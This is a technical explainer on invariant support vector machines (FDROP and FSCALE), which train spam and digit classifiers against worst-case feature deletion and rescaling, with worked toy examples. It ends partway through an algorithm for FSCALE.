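# Invariant support vector machines and feature scaling as defences against manipulated inputs

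## What is an invariant support vector machine meant to defend against?

An invariant support vector machine (Invar-SVM) is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, designed to withstand tampering with its inputs after training. The designer first specifies a transformation set, which contains the changes an opponent could make to an input without changing its true class, such as deleting a few words from a spam email. Training then minimises the classifier's loss on the worst version of each example that those changes allow, whereas ordinary training uses the example as collected. Researchers developed the method in the years after 2006, testing it on spam filtering and handwritten digits, and others later tried it on malicious PDF files.

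### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

A linear classifier represents each input as a list of numbers x, called its features, and has a list w with one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. The input goes into one class if the score is positive and into the other if it is negative. For email, the features are usually a bag of words, which counts how often each word in a vocabulary occurs in the message and ignores word order.

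Training means choosing the weights. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the ones that make this quantity as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th training example and yᵢ is its true class, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The product yᵢ w·xᵢ is the example's margin, which is positive when the example falls on the correct side and grows as the example moves further into it. The term max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) is the hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. A misclassified example therefore has a loss of at least 1, so lowering the summed hinge loss also lowers an upper bound on the number of training errors, as Globerson and Roweis (2006) point out in *Nightmare at Test Time*. The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, penalises large weights, and the constant C sets how much the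 loss counts relative to that penalty. Many versions also include a bias, a constant added to every score, which can be treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.

An SVM can also draw curved boundaries with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs as a scalar product in another feature space. A straight boundary in that space can be curved in the original features.

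In the linear case the score is a plain sum, so the margin splits into one piece per feature. The piece belonging to feature j is y times wⱼ times xⱼ. This is its margin contribution, the amount by which it pushes the example towards the correct class. A toy spam filter with five words and no bias makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose training has produced the weights below, and a spam email (y = +1) arrives with these counts:

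| Word | Weight | Count | Margin contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| free | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| click | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| meeting | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| regards | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

The score is 3.5, so the filter easily catches the email and the hinge loss is zero. But the word "viagra" contributes 3.0 of that score. If the spammer writes "v1agra" instead, a string for which the filter has no weight, the count of "viagra" drops to zero and the score falls to 0.5. The email still counts as spam, but adding one more "meeting" lowers the score to −0.1 and the email reaches the inbox. If the spammer had left "viagra" alone, it would have taken six extra "meeting"s to get the email through. Removing "click" would have lowered the score by only 0.4.

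The squared-weight penalty already works against this kind of concentration. "Viagra" accounts for 2.25 of the toy filter's total of 3.11 in squared weights. If two words always appeared together, once each, a weight of 0.5 on both would give the same score as a weight of 1 on one of them, at half the penalty. Globerson and Roweis accept that such a penalty spreads weight more evenly, but they object that it shrinks weights in the same way whatever the task, without considering which features might vanish from a given email. They wanted weight spread evenly over enough features that no small group of them decides the outcome, and they wanted the spreading to follow from a stated threat.

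### Tampering at test time and tampering with the training data

An opponent can attack a classifier during or after training. In an evasion attack, the opponent changes an input at test time so that the classifier mislabels it. In a poisoning attack, the opponent corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes the two by what the attacker can manipulate, which is only test data in evasion but also training data in poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes them by stage, with poisoning during training and evasion during deployment.

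A spammer who types "v1agra" to get past a spam filter is evading it, while one who knows that the filter retrains on incoming mail, and sends messages designed to teach it the wrong associations, is poisoning it. The poisoner may not want any particular email to get through. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe poisoning as a way to cause a denial of service by increasing the filter's mistakes until it is useless. The NIST taxonomy lists SVMs among the models that researchers have shown how to poison.

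The Invar-SVM addresses evasion only, because its training takes the collected examples and their labels as correct. The search for the worst version of an example starts from the example as collected and keeps its label. The objective includes no check on whether an example belongs in the training set. If an attacker had planted a spam message labelled as legitimate, training would look for the worst variants of that message and try to keep all of them on the legitimate side.

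### From known invariances to a model of an opponent

The term "invariant" comes from work on pattern recognition that did not involve an attacker. A slightly rotated 7 is still a 7, but a small training set may not show this, so a designer can supply it as prior knowledge. One way is to add "virtual" examples, which are copies of the training digits shifted or rotated a little. DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, reviewed the known ways of building such knowledge into SVM training and reported what was then the lowest test error on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Another way is to build the knowledge into the kernel. Chapelle and Schölkopf (2001), in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, argued that choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a representation of the data, which should therefore reflect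 the transformations known to be harmless. On a digit task, their kernels did better than the virtual-example method they used as a benchmark.

Invariant support vector machines were meant to defend against opponents like spammers, who misspelled words typical of spam and padded their messages with words typical of ordinary mail. Each time filter designers adapted, the spammers changed tactics. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images. When designers responded by extracting text from the images, the spammers added random noise to them.

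*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this contest into a formal game, and Biggio and Roli date the field of adversarial machine learning to that paper. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but also credit Dalvi's group, together with Lowd and Meek, with showing that linear spam filters were vulnerable to it. The filter in the game is naive Bayes, which estimates from the training mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and combines these ratios as if words occurred independently. On a logarithmic scale, this is again a sum with one term per word. Each change to an email lowers the spammer's utility, and getting the email through raises it, so the spammer looks for the changes that flip the filter's decision with the smallest loss of utility. The defender then adjusts the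 filter in response. For each incoming email, the adjusted filter works out which original spam messages this spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With false alarms weighted ten times as heavily as missed spam, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words per email, it missed all 481. The adjusted filter missed 93 and raised no false alarms, while the plain one raised two. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

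The filter's defeat is better supported than its recovery. Twenty added words were enough to defeat a filter that worked reasonably well on untouched mail, and the spammer did not have to give up any of the sales pitch. The recovery is harder to interpret because the adjusted filter faced exactly the spammer it had modelled, and each side knew the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the original training data, which limited the study to evasion from the start. When they let the word-adding game run for many rounds, it never settled. The filter came to treat the spammer's added words as signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent, so its performance swung between two levels.

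Two years later Globerson and Roweis kept the game but simplified the opponent, removing the costs and estimated probabilities. Their opponent can set up to K features of each email to zero, where the designer chooses K, and their classifier, FDROP, is trained against the most damaging choice. Deletion also covers misspellings, since a misspelled word disappears from the bag of words just as an omitted one does. It does not cover added words, the attack that had thoroughly beaten naive Bayes, but the training problem can be solved exactly and efficiently. In a chapter with Teo and Smola in *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), the same researchers explain that the earlier game allows more general changes and weights different mistakes differently, but its optimal strategy is computationally hard to find and has to be approximated.

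The chapter acknowledges that an opponent who always finds the most damaging deletion is stronger than most spammers, who may know little about the filter. It defends the assumption on the grounds that a classifier prepared for the worst case needs no theory of how features will go missing. This matters because features also go missing without an opponent. A few pixels in a camera die, or a word like "hurricane" identifies spam in one season but not in the next. With few training examples and many features, some words will also look informative by chance. In the chapter's spam experiment, the filter had to learn weights for 206,908 words from 4,000 emails. Not relying heavily on any single feature helps protect against all of these problems, but according to the chapter, it can make the classifier worse than a standard SVM if nothing is ever deleted.

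In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues brought the two lines of work together and used the name Invar-SVM. They treat a rotated digit and a doctored email alike, as inputs that have changed while their class has not, and one training method can handle both if there is a practical way to find the worst case. They caution that an invariance holds only within limits. A 6 rotated too far becomes a 9. A substitution turns "Viagra" into "V1agra", which should not affect the decision, but a substitution together with an insertion can turn it into "diagram". A mirror image is harmless for a 0 or an 8 but not for a 2. The set of allowed transformations is thus the designer's assumption about which changes preserve the class, and it can be too broad or too narrow.

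### Two meanings of "feature scaling"

The phrase "feature scaling" is a trap in this literature, because it names both something the opponent does and something the designer does.

In the first meaning, scaling is a manipulation. Teo and colleagues let the modelled adversary multiply the counts of up to K words in an email by factors between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and call the resulting classifier FSCALE. A spammer who uses "viagra" once where the toy email has it twice has scaled that feature by 0.5, and the score of that email drops from 3.5 to 2.0. The chapter in *Dataset Shift* mentions the same extension of feature deletion, and Rota Bulò and colleagues have it in mind when they list "rescaling" among the manipulations that the Invar-SVM handles. (Teo and colleagues also speak of scaling digits, by which they mean enlarging or shrinking the image.)

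In the second meaning, the ordinary one in machine learning, the designer rescales, normalises or weights the features before training. Rota Bulò and colleagues divide each pixel value by 255 so that all values lie between 0 and 1. The *Dataset Shift* chapter replaces word counts with the presence or absence of each word, then scales each email's feature vector to length 1. This kind of scaling applies to every example, manipulated or not, and happens before the model has any weights for an opponent to exploit.

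Preprocessing can still affect accuracy. The chapter and the paper by Teo and colleagues both test feature deletion on the same public spam data but report different accuracies, which the chapter attributes to the difference in preprocessing.

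## How is a classifier trained to withstand deleted features?

FDROP keeps the weight penalty of an ordinary SVM and changes only the loss. For each training example it uses the hinge loss that would remain after an opponent had deleted the K most useful features. Globerson and Roweis write the training problem as

minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ hᵢ(w), where hᵢ(w) = max over αᵢ of max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·(xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ)))

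Here αᵢ has one entry per feature, which is 1 if the opponent deletes that feature from example i and 0 otherwise, and exactly K entries are 1. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the deleted features become zero and the others keep their values. In this minimax problem, the designer chooses w to minimise the total, while the opponent, who can see w, chooses each αᵢ to maximise it. The opponent can delete different features from each example, so one spam message may lose "viagra" and the next may lose "free". If the filter has a bias, the opponent cannot delete it.

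Globerson and Roweis describe the opponent as deleting up to K features, although their formula requires exactly K. The difference rarely matters with bag-of-words features, because deleting a word that is not in an email has no effect.

### Finding the worst deletion

For a linear classifier, a computer can find the worst deletion by sorting, without searching through every set of K features in the formula. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 of them. Sorting works because the margin is a sum of margin contributions, so deleting a feature subtracts that feature's contribution and leaves the rest unchanged. The worst deletion therefore removes the K largest contributions. If sᵢ is their sum, the worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ).

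The toy email's score of 3.5 included 3.0 from "viagra", 1.0 from "free" and 0.4 from "click". With K = 1, the opponent deletes "viagra" and the score falls to 0.5. The margin is below 1, so the hinge loss is 0.5. With K = 2, the opponent also deletes "free", which lowers the score to −0.5 and raises the loss to 1.5. Ordinary SVM training uses only the untouched email, whose loss is zero, so this email does not prompt any change to the weights.

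### Turning the game into one quadratic program

When the weights are known, sorting the features finds the worst deletion. During training, however, the weights change, and the ranking of the features changes with them. Globerson and Roweis therefore reformulated the opponent's choice of deletions so that a standard solver can find the weights and the worst deletion together.

They first let the opponent delete fractions of features, so that each entry of αᵢ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as the entries still add up to K. The opponent's problem is then a linear program, meaning both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear. The extra freedom does not help the opponent. Deleting half of "viagra" and half of "free" does 2.0 of damage to the toy email, whereas deleting all of "viagra" does 3.0. Shifting deletion from a smaller contribution to a larger one never reduces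 the damage, so at least one of the best choices deletes only whole features. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, prove a related result for an opponent whose deletions count towards a fixed limit by an amount that differs between features. The opponent's best choice may then leave one feature partly deleted, because the limit can be reached partway through deleting it.

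The relaxed problem still multiplies w by αᵢ, and both are unknown, which could make it non-convex. Linear programming offers a way around this. Every maximisation of this kind has a dual, a minimisation over other variables that reaches the same value. For example i the dual is

sᵢ = minimum of K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, subject to vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ wⱼ xᵢⱼ

The variable zᵢ acts as a threshold. The sum is K times the threshold plus the amount by which each contribution exceeds it. For the toy email with K = 2, a threshold of 1.0 gives 2 × 1.0 plus an excess of 2.0 for "viagra", or 4.0, which is the sum of the two largest contributions. A threshold of 0 would give 4.4 and a threshold of 2 would give 5.0, so minimising over the threshold gives the right answer.

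Since the designer is also minimising, the two minimisations merge into one. In slightly condensed form, the whole problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ ≥ 0, zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ wⱼ xᵢⱼ

The opponent no longer appears in the formula. The problem is now a convex quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints, which standard software can solve exactly in polynomial time.

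FDROP has many more variables than an ordinary SVM because it needs one vᵢⱼ for every pair of an example and a feature. With n examples and d features, an ordinary SVM needs about n + d variables, while FDROP needs a number proportional to n times d. For 100 images of 784 pixels, FDROP has 78,400 vᵢⱼ alone, compared with about 884 variables for the SVM. Each constraint involves relatively few variables, and Globerson and Roweis considered the program practical to solve with around 1,000 examples and 1,000 features.

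A second use of duality, this time on the whole program, gives a formula for the trained weights:

w = Σᵢ yᵢ aᵢ xᵢ ∘ (1 − λᵢ)

The coefficients aᵢ lie between 0 and C, and the entries of λᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K. As in an ordinary SVM, FDROP's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, but the examples have features deleted. A feature can be partly deleted, even though the opponent gains nothing by deleting only part of it.

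For example, suppose the toy email were the only training example, with C = 1 and no bias. An ordinary SVM would weight the words in proportion to their counts, about 0.18 each for "viagra" and "free" and 0.09 for each of the others. The margin would be exactly 1, and deleting "viagra" would reduce it to 0.64. FDROP with K = 1 gives all five words a weight of 0.2. The margin is then 1.4 with nothing deleted, and exactly 1 after deleting either of the words that occur twice. "Viagra" and "free" now tie as the most damaging deletion, so λ splits the deletion equally between them. Fractions appear in the solution where training has made the largest contributions equal.

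### Training on large data

The quadratic program becomes impractical on real collections of email. The spam experiment in the *Dataset Shift* chapter, from the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, would require about 828 million of the vᵢⱼ, one for each combination of its 4,000 training emails and 206,908 words. In a standard interior-point solver, memory grows with the square of the number of variables and the time per iteration with its cube. Even for the MNIST digits, Teo and colleagues estimated that the program would have around ten million variables and called it impractical.

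The chapter instead uses a bundle method, which works on the original problem and goes back to sorting. It relies on the worst-case loss being convex in w. For any fixed deletion the hinge loss is convex, and the largest of several convex functions is convex too. The loss does have kinks, for instance where two features swap places in the ranking, and at a kink there is no gradient. There is always a subgradient, however, which is the slope of a plane that touches the function at that point and lies nowhere above it. The method repeats these steps:

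1. For the current weights, sort each example's margin contributions, delete the K largest, and compute the total loss and its subgradient.
2. Use them to draw a plane that touches the total loss at the current weights and lies on or below it everywhere else. Add this plane to those from earlier rounds. At any point, the highest of the planes is an underestimate of the loss, or zero is if all of them are negative there.
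3. Find the weights that minimise ½‖w‖² plus C times this underestimate, and make them the current weights.
4. Compare the true objective at the current weights with the minimum of the approximate one. The best achievable value lies between the two, so stop when the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.

The third step is a small quadratic program with roughly one constraint per plane. In *Bundle Methods for Regularized Risk Minimization*, Teo, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2010) put the usual number of planes in the tens to hundreds and prove that the number of rounds grows no faster than 1/ε. The chapter reports that FDROP converges within a few hundred rounds at most. Each round takes time and memory proportional to n times d, so doubling the number of emails roughly doubles both.

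If an example's worst-case loss is zero, the subgradient is also zero. Otherwise, the subgradient is −yᵢ times the damaged example, which is the original example with the K deleted features set to zero. A step against the subgradient adds yᵢ times the damaged example to the weights. This is almost the same as the update of the perceptron, an early linear classifier that learns by adding each misclassified example, multiplied by its label, to its weights.

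The bundle method uses this slope to place a plane and does not step along it directly. Teo and colleagues also describe a training method that does take the step, one example at a time. It finds the worst version of the example, shrinks all the weights a little and, if that version violates the margin, adds a fraction of it. Here is one such step on the toy email with K = 1, shrinking the weights by a tenth and adding a tenth of the damaged email:

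| Word | Weight before | Count after deletion | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | 1.5 | 0 | 1.35 |
| free | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 |
| click | 0.4 | 1 | 0.46 |
| meeting | −0.6 | 1 | −0.44 |
| regards | −0.3 | 1 | −0.17 |

Without "viagra" the email now scores 1.15, up from 0.5, and its hinge loss is zero. The weight of "viagra" fell because the penalty shrank it and the email, with that word deleted, did nothing to raise it. The weights of the remaining spam words rose because the update added more than the penalty removed. The weights of "meeting" and "regards" also moved towards spam, since both words occur in this email, but in a full training set the legitimate emails containing them would move them back. In an ordinary SVM the same step would have shrunk all five weights by a tenth, leaving their proportions unchanged.

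With K = 2, the damaged email also loses "free", so the weight of "free" shrinks too. The only spam word left to learn from is "click", and the step raises the damaged email's score only from −0.5 to −0.15. FDROP can shift influence to other features only if the example has others that point to its class, and a larger K leaves fewer of them.

### Tests with artificially deleted features

Globerson and Roweis first tried FDROP on a synthetic task with 20 features. They assigned the labels at random according to a logistic rule, in which the probability of a class depends on a weighted sum of the features. The first feature had a weight of 5 and the other 19 had weights of −2, so any classifier not designed to handle deletion would probably rely heavily on the first. They trained an ordinary SVM and FDROP with K = 1 on intact data, then set the first feature to zero in a growing share of the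 test examples.

The SVM's error rose as deletions became more frequent, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. All the plotted error rates lay between 20% and 30%. To explain the difference, Globerson and Roweis checked which feature the modelled opponent had deleted during training. It had deleted the first feature in every positive example that contained it. This confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but the task was close to ideal for FDROP because one feature was dominant, only that feature ever disappeared, and K had the right value.

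Globerson and Roweis ran a harder test on MNIST digits, using the 12 pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5, on which a linear SVM had an error rate above 5%. They trained on only 50 intact images of each digit, tested on 300 images with between 0 and 150 pixels deleted, and repeated the experiment on 20 random subsets of the data. FDROP's error rose less than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted.

When K was 50, the modelled opponent's pixel deletions made a 5 in the training images look like a 3, an 8 like a 5 and a 9 like a 7. The opponent in training was therefore severe, because it erased the strokes that distinguish the two digits in each pair.

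The pixels deleted from the test images were chosen at random rather than by that opponent. This explains why the best K for the pair 4 and 7 was only about 25 when 50 pixels were missing from each test image. Random deletions do much less harm than targeted ones. Deleting one of the toy email's five words at random lowers its score by 0.7 points on average, while deleting the most damaging one lowers it by 3.0. Preparing for 25 targeted deletions can therefore be enough, or more than enough, for 50 random ones. Averaged over the digit pairs, the best K rose with the number of deleted pixels but stayed between about 10 and 20.

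Globerson and Roweis chose K on a separate set of 200 images that had undergone the same deletions as the test images. They tuned the SVM on those images too, so the comparison between the two methods was fair. But the designer of a spam filter usually has no examples of future tampering. The chapter recommends choosing K by validation and notes that this can select K = 0, which is an ordinary SVM, when deletion training does not help. If the validation data are clean and the opponent has not yet acted, the same procedure could select K = 0 and leave the filter unprotected against later deletions.

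Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, object that training for worst-case deletion takes a lot of computation and that such deletion is much rarer in practice than random deletion. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, make the same objection and train an SVM to minimise its average loss over random deletions. This suits features that go missing by chance, but is less suited to an opponent who chooses which pixels to delete.

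Later experiments included such an opponent. In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) first repeated the random-deletion test on the digits 4 and 7 and reported lower errors than those published for FDROP. They noted that this test departs from the adversarial setting, and added one in which a greedy opponent deletes the most valuable features of each test example. In the longer journal version with Xiao, they compared their method under adversarial deletion with an ordinary SVM and with the method of Teo and colleagues, which includes FDROP as a special case. On spam and breast cancer data, their method and Teo's were about equally accurate, and both did better than the SVM. On two collections of digits, their method was clearly better than the other two.

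Their method also trains on simulated deletions, but it replaces the penalty on squared weights with a cap on the size of every weight. They argue that a squared penalty still permits one large weight alongside many small ones, whereas a cap forces the classifier to use many features. The advantage appeared on the digit data, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and the classifier can spread its weight over many of them. The spam and cancer data had far fewer features, 57 and 10 respectively.

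In the MNIST digit experiments, when every pixel counted equally toward the opponent's deletion limit, even a small limit was enough to "completely devastate" all the classifiers, including both that had trained for deletion. Dekel and colleagues therefore made informative pixels count more toward the limit, reasoning that a designer could protect those pixels, for example with a more fault-tolerant sensor. Their MNIST results hold for an opponent under that restriction. The random deletions in the original MNIST test, up to 150 pixels per image, were mild by comparison.

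### Deleting the same features from every example

FDROP's opponent can delete different features from each example, but some of the failures that motivated it remove the same features from every example. A dead camera pixel is missing from every image, and a word that goes out of season disappears from all the mail. Globerson and Roweis also considered uniform deletion, in which the opponent chooses a single set of K features and removes it from the whole data set.

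An opponent who must delete the same features from every example is weaker than FDROP's, who can choose a different deletion for each example but could also make the same one everywhere. A classifier trained for uniform deletion could therefore be less pessimistic. The training problem is still convex in w, but it is much harder to solve. FDROP's opponent lowers each margin separately, so sorting the features by their contribution to that margin finds the worst deletion. Sorting no longer works when one deletion applies to all examples, because the opponent must maximise a sum of hinge losses, each of which stays at zero until its own margin falls below 1.

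Suppose that "free" and "click" each add 1.5 to an email's margin and no other word adds anything. Deleting either word leaves a margin of 1.5 and no loss, but deleting both leaves a margin of zero and a loss of 1. Ranking words by the loss caused by deleting each one alone would put both at the bottom, although together they are the worst pair to lose for this email. Other emails depend on other combinations, so the opponent cannot find the worst set by choosing one word at a time.

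Allowing fractional deletions does not make the method work here. Deleting some set of whole features is still among the opponent's best choices, but finding that set means maximising a convex function, and Globerson and Roweis saw no efficient way to do this. Trying every set is easy for one feature out of 20, but their experiments often needed a K of at least 10, and there are more than 10²² ways to choose 10 pixels out of 784. FDROP is easier to train because it assumes the stronger opponent.

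### Why kernels are a problem

An ordinary SVM can draw a curved boundary because its dual problem uses the training examples only through their scalar products, which a kernel can replace. FDROP's dual uses scalar products of damaged examples, and the amount of damage is one of the unknowns. The problem stays convex with a linear classifier, but according to the chapter it is typically not convex with a nonlinear kernel, so a solver may return a suboptimal solution.

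A kernel that squares the scalar product in effect gives the classifier a feature for every pair of words, such as "viagra" together with "free". Deleting "viagra" removes every pair that contains it, so its effect depends on which other words remain, and sorting single words by their contribution no longer finds the worst deletion. Allowing fractional deletions does not solve the problem. If the opponent deletes a fraction p of "viagra" and a fraction q of "free", the value of the pair is multiplied by (1 − p)(1 − q). The opponent's program then contains products of its unknowns, so it is no longer linear and cannot be replaced by its linear-programming dual.

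Teo and colleagues show that the training problem remains convex with a kernel. For any one fixed change to an example, the score is linear in the classifier's weights in the kernel's feature space, so the hinge loss is convex in those weights. The worst loss over all the allowed changes is therefore convex too. However, the quick way of finding the worst deletion no longer works with a kernel, so training can't be written as a single quadratic program. An Invar-SVM can still use a kernel if the designer has another way to find the worst version of an example, such as trying every change on a short list.

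## How does the method extend to rescaled features and other transformations?

The only step in training FDROP that is specific to deletion is the sorting that finds the worst features to delete. If a designer can find the worst rotation of a digit, or the worst rescaling of an email's word counts, the rest of the training works unchanged. Teo and colleagues used this to generalise the method to any transformation set and any number of classes, and the training problem is still convex.

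### A worst-case loss for any transformation

A classifier for ten digits needs ten scores per image, one for each digit. Teo and colleagues write f(x, y) for the score of label y on input x, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score, ȳ(x). The designer sets a loss Δ(y, y′, s) for predicting y′ when the true label is y and the transformation s has altered the input. In their experiments, the loss was 1 for any wrong label and 0 for the right one.

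An opponent who can see the classifier would pick the transformation with the highest cost:

worst-case cost = max over s of Δ(y, ȳ(s(x)), s)

This quantity is a poor target for training, because it stays flat until a prediction changes and then jumps. Teo and colleagues minimise a smoother substitute:

ℓ(x, y, f) = max over y′ and s of { Γ(y, y′) [f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)] + Δ(y, y′, s) }

The term in square brackets is the score of label y′ minus the score of the true label after s has altered the input, so it is negative when the true label scores higher. The nonnegative factor Γ lets the designer treat some confusions as more serious than others. Teo and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments.

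With two classes, the formula reduces to the hinge loss. Let the two labels have opposite scores, f(x, y) = ½ y w·x. The bracket is then −y w·s(x) for the wrong label and zero for the right one, so ℓ is the largest value of max(0, 1 − y w·s(x)) over the allowed transformations. If the transformations are deletions of up to K features, ℓ is the loss that FDROP minimises.

Teo and colleagues prove that ℓ is convex in the classifier f for any set of transformations, by the same argument given earlier for deletions. For a fixed label y′ and transformation s, the expression in braces is linear in f plus the constant Δ. Taking the maximum preserves convexity, even over infinitely many pairs (y′, s), so ℓ is convex whether the set is a list of twenty unrelated distortions or a continuous range of angles.

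They also prove that ℓ is never smaller than the worst-case cost. Let s\* be the costliest transformation and y\* the label the classifier predicts after it. The classifier predicts the highest-scoring label, so f(s\*(x), y\*) is at least f(s\*(x), y), and the bracket for this pair is zero or more. The expression in braces is therefore at least Δ(y, y\*, s\*), which is the worst-case cost. Since ℓ is the maximum of this expression over all pairs, it is also at least the worst-case cost.

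This bound guarantees that, when every error carries a penalty of 1, no allowed transformation can make the classifier mislabel a training example whose loss is below 1. The guarantee applies only to that example and that set of transformations, so it does not extend to new emails.

The penalty Δ for a wrong label may depend on the transformation. Teo and colleagues suggest making it small when the transformation leaves an input almost impossible to label, as with a badly over-exposed photograph. A small Δ lowers the margin the classifier needs, but it doesn't cap the loss. With two classes and Γ = 1, the loss on a transformed input is max(0, Δ − y w·s(x)). If Δ is 0.1, a margin of 0.1 is enough to avoid any loss, but a margin of −3 still incurs a loss of 3.1. A designer who wants to disregard a transformation entirely has to leave it out of the set.

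### Training with a routine that finds the worst case

As with FDROP, the worst case gives the loss and its slope at the current weights. Training therefore uses a routine that returns the worst transformation in the set, and never a formula for the set itself.

The hard part is now that routine's search for the worst transformation. If it returns one that isn't the worst, the computed loss is too low and the guarantee for training examples no longer holds.

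Teo and colleagues write the objective as the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². This is the earlier objective with C = 1/(λn), so a larger λ penalises the weights more heavily. The full problem has a constraint for every combination of example, label and transformation. If the transformations form a continuous range, there are infinitely many constraints, and solving the problem exactly is practically impossible.

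Their remedy is to add constraints only when the current classifier violates them. They adapted SVMStruct, a solver for tasks such as parsing, in which each label is a whole tree and there are far too many trees to list. By treating a transformation and a label together as one compound label, they could reuse its procedure:

1. Start with zero weights and an empty list for each training example.
2. Take an example and find the transformation and label that give the largest loss under the current weights.
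3. If this loss exceeds the largest loss on the example's list by more than a tolerance ε, add the pair to the list and solve the quadratic program again, using only listed pairs.
4. Continue through the examples, and stop after a full pass that adds nothing.

An empty list counts as a loss of zero. When the procedure stops, no allowed transformation, listed or not, can raise an example's loss by more than ε above the value that the quadratic program used.

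We again use the toy spam email as the only training example, with C = 1, no bias and deletion of one word. At zero weights every deletion is equally bad, so we assume the routine returns the email without "viagra". Solving the program gives "free" a weight of 0.29, "viagra" zero and the other three words 0.14 each. The worst deletion is then "free", which leaves a loss of 0.57, so we add that version to the list. Solving again gives all five words a weight of 0.2. No deletion leaves a margin below 1, so training stops. It has used two of the five possible deletions and reached the same weights as the full quadratic program.

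Teo and colleagues carry over the convergence proof for SVMStruct, in which the work grows no faster than 1/ε². They state that a closer analysis improves this to 1/ε but omit the details. Joachims, Finley and Yu point out in *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs* that this type of solver keeps a separate list of constraints for each example, so the quadratic program tends to grow with the training set and the running time grows faster than the number of examples. Their alternative keeps one list for the whole training set and adds a single constraint on the total loss in each round. The number of constraints it needs is at most proportional to C/ε, however many examples there are.

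Each of those constraints is a plane touching the total loss, as in the bundle method used for FDROP. Teo and colleagues used both SVMStruct and a bundle solver in their experiments. *Lower Bounds for BMRM and Faster Rates for Training SVMs* (2009) proves a lower bound on the number of rounds such bundle solvers can need. The paper calls this result somewhat surprising because the solvers converge much faster in practice on many data sets.

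Teo and colleagues adapted their one-example-at-a-time method, shown earlier on the toy email, from *Pegasos*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro. Step t multiplies the weights by 1 − 1/t and, if the worst version of the example has a positive loss, adds y/(λt) times that version. If the weight vector is then longer than √(2R₀/λ), where R₀ is the objective at zero weights, the method shrinks it to that length. The best weights can't be longer, because their penalty alone would exceed R₀, so zero weights would do better.

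After T steps, the average of the classifiers from all steps has an objective within R²(1 + log T)/(2λT) of the best possible, provided T covers a whole number of passes through the data. Halving the gap takes roughly twice as many steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast this with earlier analyses of stochastic methods, in which it took about four times as many.

The constant R is an upper limit on the size of the loss's slope. With two classes, that size is the length of the transformed example's feature vector, so allowing more transformations can weaken the guarantee. If the opponent may multiply word counts by 8, the worst version of an email can have a vector up to eight times as long as the original's, and the bound can be up to 64 times as loose.

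Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs*, say stochastic methods of this kind are often frustrating to use because they are sensitive to the step sizes and it is hard to know when to stop. Their solver also handles one example at a time and calls the same worst-case routine, but it calculates the best step size from a formula and can compute an upper bound on its distance from the optimum. Its convergence rate holds even if the routine finds the worst case only approximately. They designed the solver for structured labels, but with compound labels it should also suit an Invar-SVM with a finite transformation set.

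### FSCALE: rescaled word counts

FDROP's opponent can only set word counts to zero, so it can't imitate a spammer who repeats innocent words. FSCALE's opponent can, because it multiplies counts by factors that may be greater than 1. It can turn an email x into any vector x ∘ α in which every entry of α lies between l and u, where l ≤ 1 ≤ u, and at most K entries differ from 1.

Multiplying a count by a factor α changes the margin by (α − 1) times that word's margin contribution. The change is linear in α, so the most damaging factor is always at one end of the range. If a word pushes the email towards its correct class, the opponent multiplies its count by l, and the margin falls by (1 − l) times the contribution. If a word pushes the other way, the opponent multiplies its count by u, and the margin falls by (u − 1) times the size of the contribution. The worst transformation applies the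 K most damaging of these changes, which the following algorithm finds:

1. Calculate every word's margin contribution, y times its weight times its count.
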